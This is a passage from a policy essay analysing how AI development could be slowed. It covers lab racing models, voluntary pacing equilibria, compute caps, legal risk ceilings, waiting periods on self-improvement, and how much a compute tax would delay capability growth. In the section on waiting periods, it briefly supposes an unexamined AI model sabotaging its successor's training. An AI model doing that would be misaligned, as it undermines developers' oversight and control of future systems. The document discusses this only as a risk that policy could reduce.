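| Three labs choosing separately, when speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such cap | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is less drastic than a halt, because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69, 0.06 percent of a lab's compute would be more than all the compute it had at the start. The version with a 12-month cap is closer to what Amodei asked for, and it achieves about 40 percent of the full reduction in risk.

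A lab that limits its research alone achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. So the head of a lab who takes the danger seriously can do some good by stopping, contrary to what Miller's argument implies, but would probably hand the lead to someone else.

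The number of competitors also matters, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. The risk is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord. Audits might persuade labs to do more safety research, so he raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to it from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs respond by putting all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4 percent. Labs race faster when racing is safer, which offsets part of every safety improvement.

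He also finds a way to slow the labs without limiting their research. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry's frontier and raise its risk. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings, so he treats immediate publication as a benchmark.

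### How much of this is assumed

Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The number of labs and the judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40 percent come from the same example. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, that half the danger comes from models already in use, and that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. He then chooses κ so that racing labs in the model do spend half their compute this way, and that choice determines the size of the contest effect. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if everything else were right, but it cannot show that labs race because of the prize.

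The case for slowing down is weaker if the danger is lower, but it still holds. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, and the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one instead of 33 times. Below about 12 percent the set-up breaks down, because the labs would want to spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan thinks his figure should be higher because it assumes a fast takeoff. For labs spending half their compute on research, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and 0.31 percent if it is 5 percent. Both values are above 0.25 percent, so labs acting together would slow down in either case, but only a little at 5 percent.

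The whole case depends on Gan's figure for how fast safety knowledge builds up during a delay, and that figure comes from fitting the model to the 40 percent judgment.

### When restraint holds without a contract

A voluntary pledge would not last among the labs in Gan's model, because each sets its research share once and the others cannot retaliate if it goes faster than they do. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, mainly because the firms in their model can react to each other.

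Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, the danger rises with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means going at full speed throughout. For two firms that are level with safety, "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

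To sum up the danger in one number they use the effective hazard, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the rising danger does. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm would want to abandon alone. Which equilibria exist depends on λ:

| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
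| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race instead of slowing down. If the danger is smaller than that, both are better off racing, and an agreement would not help them. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, a firm gains by slowing down for a while on its own.

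An agreement is most useful between the two limits. There, both firms would rather slow down, and each will if it expects the other to, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows down alone earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing, a small loss but enough to keep it racing. A credible public promise could work here without any penalty, because once both firms believe it, neither gains by breaking it. Sacks's suggestion that the companies simply agree makes most sense in this range.

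Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Pacing also works when the firms start at the safety line or not far above it. If they start far above it, they would lose so much growth and face so many months of exposure while waiting for safety to catch up that they race on. Developers who put off an agreement might therefore find that it no longer serves their interests.

Secrecy is the other threat. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. Suppose the delay is six months and safety advances at half the full speed of AI development. A firm that cheats from the first day gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but the cheat keeps its lead. Pacing survives any delay if the danger is high enough, and fails however short the delay if the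 danger is too low. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is shorter than some limit. With a delay of any length, racing also remains a possible equilibrium at every level of danger.

Embedded evaluators, such as Fudenberg and Koh's example of METR, could help if they told rivals about a developer's progress before release. The White House accord helps less because its auditors report only to the company's board, so rivals don't learn about the progress any sooner.

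In the model, there are only two firms, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do. Three or more labs would have to monitor one another, and a lab that cut its safety research to go faster would slow the safety progress that all of them were waiting for.

### Customers and bystanders

Both models leave out customers and bystanders, whose gains and losses can point either way.

The hurdle under a common rule is the cost of waiting a month divided by what a catastrophe would destroy. For the labs it is 0.25 percent, because a month's wait costs them that fraction of their future value and a catastrophe destroys all of it. Both quantities are different for the public. Suppose advanced AI would bring people benefits worth 100 and each month of waiting costs them 1. If a catastrophe would destroy only those benefits, their hurdle is 1 percent, four times the labs', so they would want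 to go faster than the labs' agreement allows. If it would also destroy 300 worth of what people already have, their hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, the same as the labs'. If it would destroy more than that, the public would want to go slower than the labs.

In Gan's 75 percent scenario, a common rule with a hurdle of 0.75 percent would produce a takeoff of 55 months and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. With a hurdle of 2.75 percent, the labs would use about 3 percent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. So even a public eleven times as impatient as the labs would want them to go much slower than they do when racing. In the 25 percent scenario, however, a month's delay is worth only 1.7 percent at racing speed, so a public with a higher hurdle than that would prefer the race to any slowdown.

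A slowdown might benefit customers immediately. In Gan's model, nearly half of each lab's compute would move from research to serving customers. But the model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to tell whether customers would be better off with more use of weaker AI models.

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each month of an agreement would lead to deaths that neither model includes, and the case for an agreement depends on the danger from AI being large enough to outweigh them.

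## The case for direct limits by law, and the case against slowing at all

Under both a tax and an agreement, developers still choose the pace. The state could instead set a legal limit and punish any company that exceeds it. Supporters think some dangers are too great to let companies pay to exceed a limit. Other people oppose all three measures because they think slowing AI would do more harm than good.

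### Capping research compute

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes a limit with several layers, without being sure that anyone will need it. Each company could use only a fixed amount of research compute per year. Below that cap, a tax would apply once a company's use passed a threshold high enough to spare small companies, and it would rise more and more steeply as the company approached the cap. Another cap would limit each training run, so that a company could not use its whole allowance on one enormous model. That cap would also catch some cheating, since a huge training run is harder to disguise than a thousand small experiments. A company that showed it could manage faster progress safely would get a larger allowance, so safety work would become a way to earn research compute.

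The cap deals with dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as losing control of a system, while the tax deals with gradual harms that people need time to adjust to. The tax lets the most valuable research go ahead, but it weakens as AI becomes more profitable and companies become willing to pay more. A cap does not weaken as profits rise, but a regulator who sets it too low could ruin the industry. Calero also considers tradable permits, which many governments use for carbon, but rejects them because compute, unlike carbon, is more dangerous in some hands than in others.

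Calero thinks several better-known measures would work badly. A flat tax on tokens would not target catastrophic risk, which depends more on how capable the best models are than on how many people use them. It would also tax a tool that helps a nurse write notes at the same rate as one that replaces the nurse. A moratorium on data centres would take compute from customers as well as from research. It would hold back useful scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow the spread of weaker AI that could give institutions some practice in coping with the technology.

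In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute requested a six-month pause. The objection to such a pause is about timing. Calero describes a "critical window", when AI is close enough to being dangerous that researchers can study the danger directly. A month inside the window is more useful than a month before it, and a pause that ends before the window opens only postpones it. The pause may also shorten the window, because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. This creates an overhang of stored-up progress that lets the labs catch up afterwards.

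Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) keeps the assumptions about compute from his model of racing labs. Under these assumptions, a lab that stopped research for six months and then went back to using half its compute for research would finish an 18-month takeoff only about 2.4 months late, which gives an idea of the overhang's size.

A lasting slowdown also creates an overhang. The longer it continues, the cheaper it becomes to reach the forbidden level, so more companies and countries can reach it and each has more to gain by cheating. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that pausing and then restarting in a worse position would be a blunder, but sees more sense in choosing the pace of development and adjusting it as conditions change.

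Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute, compared with 64 percent in their example of a lab today. Auditors would check the company's records. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

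### A ceiling on risk

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a cap on it treats careful and reckless labs alike. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out a range of rules, from crude ones that a government could impose quickly to better ones that need preparation. The crudest is a pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers. A milder rule would set minimum shares, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so a lab that secretly used that compute to improve its models would fund the research alone and share the results with its rivals.

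The group's ideal at the time was a legal limit on risk. Each company would make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its systems are safe enough. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would then estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the law would require that chance to stay below a set level. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, switching off a model that misbehaved, or using a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient. It could go faster whenever the evidence of safety was good.

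The example limit of about 1 percent a month for each company comes from the worked example also used in Gan's model of racing labs, in which strict rules cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a risk of exactly 1 percent a month, their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months and 59 percent in 30.

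Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so assessors have to rely on their judgment. Companies would press them to find the risk small, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit leaves less room for this kind of pressure and misuse.

Gan asks whether a government can cap risk while guaranteeing that no capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit matters because a foreign rival might need only about a year to catch up. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months if a lab put all its compute into safety research, and the lab has 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both goals.

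One policy comes close to the best possible. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then does the 18 months of capability research that it would have done at full speed. Compute quadruples during the first year, so an eighth of the lab's compute can then do the work that half did before, and the rest can go to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least about 0.7 times as productive as assumed. In that worst case, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for two years but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because most of that value comes later, when compute has grown. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

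This plan seems to have a weakness in light of Calero's critical window, because the year of learning comes before the dangerous models exist. Gan accepts that the plan works less well if early safety research is less productive or its results go out of date.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It makes proposals for a law and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Under the speed limit, the developer of a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the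 first 60 to 90 days after it appeared, and an agency could extend this period.

The rule slows recursive self-improvement by adding a gap before each model can start work on the next. During the gap, people and older models continue the research. The gap also gives an unexamined model less chance to sabotage its successor's training. The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait of nine months. It pointed out that the rule does little if AI research speeds up only slowly, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

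Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it also put off the main training of its next model from November to January, and its staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lifland estimates what these steps would achieve:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
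|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period and, for the longer wait, to every improved model. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

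The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changes the lower speed from 50 to 85. Lifland also wants a longer wait, and now prefers compute caps to blocking models that lack adequate safety measures. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as highly as waiting periods or slightly higher. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a wait grow over time.

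Amodei still rejects a pause. He thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for not explaining this last belief or saying whether he would want a pause that every country joined. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not shield companies from lawsuits, but he expects companies to game their risk reports unless the law is strongly enforced.

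A strict law would also need votes in Congress. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 and 290 votes.

### When a limit beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman explained in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a regulator should set a price and when it should set an amount. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result either way, but in practice it does not know how much a company gains from doing more. It therefore can't be sure how much a company will do if it sets a price through a tax, or what the limit will cost the company if it sets an amount through a cap.

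Suppose a regulator cannot tell whether a lab is eager or reluctant, and thinks each equally likely. The first unit of research compute is worth 160 to an eager lab and 120 to a reluctant one, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Without any rule, the eager lab would use 160 units and the reluctant one 120. The table shows the best tax and the best cap for two kinds of harm. The loss is how far society falls short of the best possible result.

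| How the harm arises | Rule | Eager lab uses | Reluctant lab uses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit does 40 of harm | Tax of 40 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Every unit does 40 of harm | Cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only units beyond 100 do harm, 100 each | Tax of 50 | 110 | 70 | 750 |
| Only units beyond 100 do harm, 100 each | Cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When harm rises steadily, the tax lets the eager lab do more and the reluctant lab do less, which is right because compute is worth more to the eager lab. When harm begins at a threshold, the tax lets the eager lab cross it and makes the reluctant lab give up harmless work. Weitzman's general rule, for harm that worsens smoothly, is:

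advantage of the tax = σ² ÷ (2c²) × (c − b)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about what compute is worth to the lab, c is how fast the value of each further unit falls, and b is how fast the harm from each further unit rises. When every unit does the same harm in the example, σ² is 400, c is 1 and b is 0, so the tax is better by 200. If b is greater than c, the cap is better.

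An AI regulator would not know where the threshold was, which strengthens the case for a tax. If the threshold in the example could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each further unit would add 1 more expected harm than the last, and the tax and the cap would do equally well. With a wider range of possible thresholds, the tax would do better. But if each unit past the threshold did 1,000 of harm instead of 100, the cap would do much better, even though nobody knew where the threshold was. The argument for a cap therefore depends on both a sudden jump in danger and the size of the possible harm.

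Calero thinks catastrophic risks jump, while job losses grow smoothly. *Keep the Future Human* likewise argues for hard, unambiguous limits, including a cap on the computation that goes into a single model. In Gan's scenario, the danger rises very steeply with capability but doesn't jump. There is some evidence of a steep rise in the pace of AI research, if not in danger. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's analysis of the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic. METR puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, attributes most of the increase to AI doing research, and sees no bottleneck that would stop it.

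Others expect no such turning point. In Scientific American, a researcher named Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern and expects AI to keep progressing, possibly faster. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the companies' talk of self-improvement a "hype train". If they are right, harm rises smoothly and Weitzman's argument favours a tax, or no restraint if the harm is small.

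### The economists' case against a compute tax

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, begins with productivity. American output per hour often grew by more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF expects AI to be central to any recovery. It argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive for drug developers, weather forecasters and banks looking for fraud, and would discourage small firms most. ITIF considers mass unemployment extremely unlikely, since at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

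This argument is strongest against a tax on using AI. A tax on research compute would not raise the cost of running today's models, and might make them cheaper to use if labs moved chips from research to serving customers. The figures on jobs are not evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that data centres are capital. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed in the 1980s that, under certain assumptions, a government should not tax capital in the long run, because the effect of the tax compounds. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,320 in 30 years. If a government takes a fifth of the return each year, it grows to about $3,240, a quarter less. People and firms then invest less, so workers have worse tools and lower wages. Albrecht therefore thinks a tax meant to protect workers from AI would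 hurt them.

Albrecht is not sure that the right tax is above zero, because AI developers and chip makers create benefits they don't capture, which could justify a subsidy. He does not recommend a subsidy, because he distrusts arguments about external effects when anybody can assert that AI is wonderful or deadly. He also expects the law to be hard to write. Companies would relabel their compute to avoid a narrow definition, a broad definition would cover video games, and every industry would lobby for an exemption.

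Like Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing training, the compounding argument assumes that the investment harms nobody else. Albrecht's doubt about the harm remains. TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026) describes a proposal by Choi and Connell that is meant to avoid settling that question in advance. An independent body would tie a national sales tax on AI use to the unemployment or wage changes that AI causes, and the tax could become a subsidy. Of the policies they compare, only this one raises welfare in both of the futures they consider. But while a regulator could adjust the tax as unemployment rose, adjusting it after a single catastrophe would be too late.

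### What a year's delay would cost

ITIF's productivity figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from a slowdown. Suppose more capable AI would raise growth from 1.4 to 3 percent a year, and a slowdown delayed this by a year. Output would be about 1.6 percent lower in every later year, or nearly $500 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. A catastrophe that ended the economy would eliminate all later output. Counting output alone, the year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

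The same calculation can be done with lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a delay that cuts the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points would, in expectation, save more of those 8 billion people than it loses.

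Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.4 percent should therefore oppose the delay on either count. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, a year's delay would have to remove about a third of it to break even on output. Much of the disagreement is about whether a year of safety research could do that.

People who fear catastrophe reply that less would be lost than this, because a limit on new models leaves the existing ones in use. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts years of growth from current capabilities if companies build more data centres.

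Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows why delay may still harm customers. They get better models later, and they also wait longer for the chips that labs will free up from research once the takeoff ends. If labs could hand over those chips immediately, finishing sooner would be valuable. Gan therefore also examines a way to add safety without delay, by moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. A year of learning followed by research at the normal pace leaves an 8 percent chance, so avoiding delay gives up much of the possible safety.

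*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that slowing down has other costs, including ground lost to authoritarian governments and a political backlash if the attempt goes badly. It still favours working hard to be able to restrain development when safety requires it, because even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

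## How much a compute tax would slow capability growth

A compute tax slows AI only indirectly. It raises the price of compute, so developers buy less or move chips to other work, which reduces research and slows model improvement. The effect can shrink at each step.

### From the tax to the price

A tax of 100 percent doubles the price of compute only if sellers don't change their own prices. If every buyer had to pay the tax, Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, might cut its prices to keep selling all the chips it can make, and its shareholders would then bear part of the cost. A tax on frontier research alone gives sellers less reason to cut prices, because they can sell to customers who don't pay it.

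A tax can also leave research unchanged when compute is scarce. Suppose a lab pays $3 for an hour of chip time, would pay up to $5, and cannot get as many hours as it wants. A tax of $1.50 an hour would take most of the lab's gain, but the lab would still buy every hour it could get. There is some evidence that developers are in this position. A financial model of data centres from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that companies care most about how long it takes to get electricity to a site, and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. But the model is about which countries attract data centres, so it is weak evidence about a tax that doubled the cost of research.

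Compute is growing so fast that a modest tax would cause only a short delay. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If a developer's compute grows at that rate and its spending stays as planned, a 10 percent tax puts it one month behind where it would otherwise have been, and a 100 percent tax puts it seven months behind. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a commentary from the time of GPT-4, similarly argues that a tax on the use of models would cause little delay unless it made up most of the cost, because the price of compute falls so quickly.

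A fixed tax per unit of compute becomes stricter as chips improve and the price of compute falls. Suppose a unit costs $1 today and carries a tax of $1. If the price falls to 50 cents, the developer pays $1.50 in all, and the tax rate has risen from 100 to 200 percent without a new law. A percentage tax would also fall to 50 cents, so the developer would pay $1 in all.

### From the price to the compute

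Nobody has measured how frontier developers respond to a tax on training compute, because none of them has paid one. The nearest evidence comes from years when compute was getting cheaper. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses estimates of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This measures how much a lab changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative prices change. At zero, the mix stays the same whatever the prices.

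The result depends on how compute is measured. If it is measured in operations, the elasticity is 2.58, so doubling the price would lead a lab to use about a sixth as much compute per researcher. If it is measured by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is indistinguishable from zero. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper.

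Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two, and their data is weak, with only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. They also assume that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, although final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

The gap between the two results affects how much compute a lab uses more than it affects the pace of research. Suppose a lab spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on compute, which is close to one estimate of the cost of training models. A tax then doubles the price of compute while the budget stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, the lab cuts its compute by 70 percent, hires 80 percent more researchers and does about 31 percent less research. With an elasticity of zero, it cuts compute, staff and research by 40 percent each.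 So the more easily a lab can replace compute with staff, the more it will cut compute and the less its research will fall.

In practice the labs could hardly all hire 80 percent more researchers at once, so wages would rise and research would fall by more than 31 percent. A lab also could not escape a tax on research compute by replacing experiments with automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that either people or copies of a frontier model can do, and the copies run on compute, so the tax would apply to them too.

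### From compute to capability

Developers also find better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly gain. For the main stage of training, one estimate is threefold, and another is 2.5-fold for frontier-size models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. For the whole process, the estimates are 3.5-fold and tenfold. At gains of 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, a lab with half as much training compute could still match the model it had planned, but four to nine months later.

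The lab would still be behind where it would have been without the tax, because it would have found those better methods anyway. It might also find them more slowly, since testing new methods takes experiments that use compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, each accounts for about half of the progress, so a tax on final runs alone would barely affect the half that comes from methods.

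Better training methods also reduce the tax companies pay. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens instead, notes that a company pays half as much tax on operations once it needs half as many to produce the same output. At a 3.5-fold efficiency gain a year, the tax on training a model of a given ability falls by about 70 percent each year. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that a tax may encourage companies to develop more efficient training methods. Those methods would lower the tax bill, but a lab could also use them to build a stronger model with the compute it has left.

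Work on time horizons suggests a stronger link between compute and capability. A model's time horizon is the time people need to complete software tasks that the model can do with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, and that better methods come from compute spent on experiments. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

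Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but used different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

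A tax at a constant percentage lowers the amount of compute but not its growth rate. In one model, it therefore sets developers back by a fixed number of months, after which capability grows as fast as before. Slowing growth would require a tax that kept rising. If spending stayed on its planned path, halving compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year would require a tax of about 80 percent after one year, 230 percent after two and 500 percent after three.

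Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI projects, models that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates already look too late. In the paper's data, time horizons doubled every seven months, whereas METR reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Unless compute growth has sped up just as much, something else is contributing, and the paper's model leaves out the most obvious candidate, AI doing research.

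If AI's contribution to research grows large enough, capability could accelerate without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, made research and development at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Past the 15 percent threshold, a constant tax would still slow research, but developers' progress would speed up even if their compute stopped growing.

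### A worked example

Gan's takeoff model allows a rough calculation of the delay, because it includes both the growth of compute and the help that stronger models give to research. If T is the number of months to the end of the takeoff, then:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T₀, the length of the takeoff at full speed, is 18 months. x₀/x is the compute the lab would spend on capability research at full speed divided by what it actually spends. The exponent ε is 1/2, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. It is below 1 partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve, and γ is ln 2 ÷ 12 per month.

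The formula assumes that a takeoff requires a fixed total of research, weighted by how much stronger models speed it up. A lab with less compute takes longer to accumulate that total. Halving its research compute cuts its capacity to 71 percent of the original, so after 18 months it has done 71 percent of the work. The remaining 29 percent takes only about four more months, because compute has grown eightfold since the start.

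Suppose a tax begins on the first day of the takeoff, sellers don't cut their prices, and each lab spends the same total on research compute and the tax together. A 100 percent tax then halves research compute:

e^(γT) = 1 + √2 × (2.83 − 1) ≈ 3.59

This gives a T of about 22.1 months, a delay of about four. To delay the end by a year, to 30 months, the right-hand side must equal 5.66. That means cutting compute by a factor of 6.5, which requires a tax of about 550 percent. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026. Under such a tax, the same money would buy about $0.9 billion of compute, and the other $5 billion would go to the government. Reaching the 69-month pace that labs would choose under a common rule would mean cutting compute by a factor of more than 800, which requires a tax of more than 80,000 percent.

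These are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumption that total spending stays the same. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show how far labs would cut back. The table compares three possible responses.

| | Spending rises: a doubled price cuts compute by 29% | Spending stays fixed: a doubled price cuts compute by 50% | Spending falls: a doubled price cuts compute by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
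| Takeoff with a 10% tax | 18.3 months | 18.5 months | 19.1 months |
| Takeoff with a 100% tax | 20.0 months | 22.1 months | 26.6 months |
| Tax needed for a 30-month takeoff | About 4,100% | About 550% | About 155% |
| Tax needed for a 69-month takeoff | About 70 million% | More than 80,000% | About 2,800% |

A 10 percent tax delays the end of the takeoff by about a month at most. A 100 percent tax delays it by two to nine months, so how labs respond matters as much as the rate. The right-hand column is more likely if labs would readily move chips to waiting customers, and the left-hand column is more likely if they are determined to win the market.

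The value of ε matters less. With fixed spending, a 100 percent tax delays an 18-month takeoff by about 2.6 months if ε is 1/4 and by 5.4 months if ε is 1. The model also takes compute growth as given. A tax could slow that growth by taking money that labs would have spent on chips, but labs that responded by serving more customers would earn more to spend on chips.

A four-month delay has some benefit in Gan's scenario, where halving capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent if safety research continues as before. If the tax also halved the compute for safety research, the chance would be almost 75 percent with the other assumptions unchanged. This is because the labs would learn about safety more slowly and spend longer exposed to the danger of the models they already had.

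### Whether labs spend less on safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how labs divide their compute between safety and performance when the price of compute changes. In its model, labs buy compute at a common price and compete for a prize. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total performance. If a disaster occurs, no lab gets the prize and every lab suffers further harm.

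Three numbers determine the outcome. Performance rises with the compute spent on it at a rate β, and safety rises with the compute spent on it at a rate α. The third number, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. When identical labs face a higher price, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises if and only if:

θ > α ÷ β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab with even odds of avoiding a disaster halves its compute for both safety research and performance. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 50 to 59 percent, because a less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, its chance falls to 46 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more than the fall in performance. In that second case, a compute tax would slow the labs but make them more dangerous.

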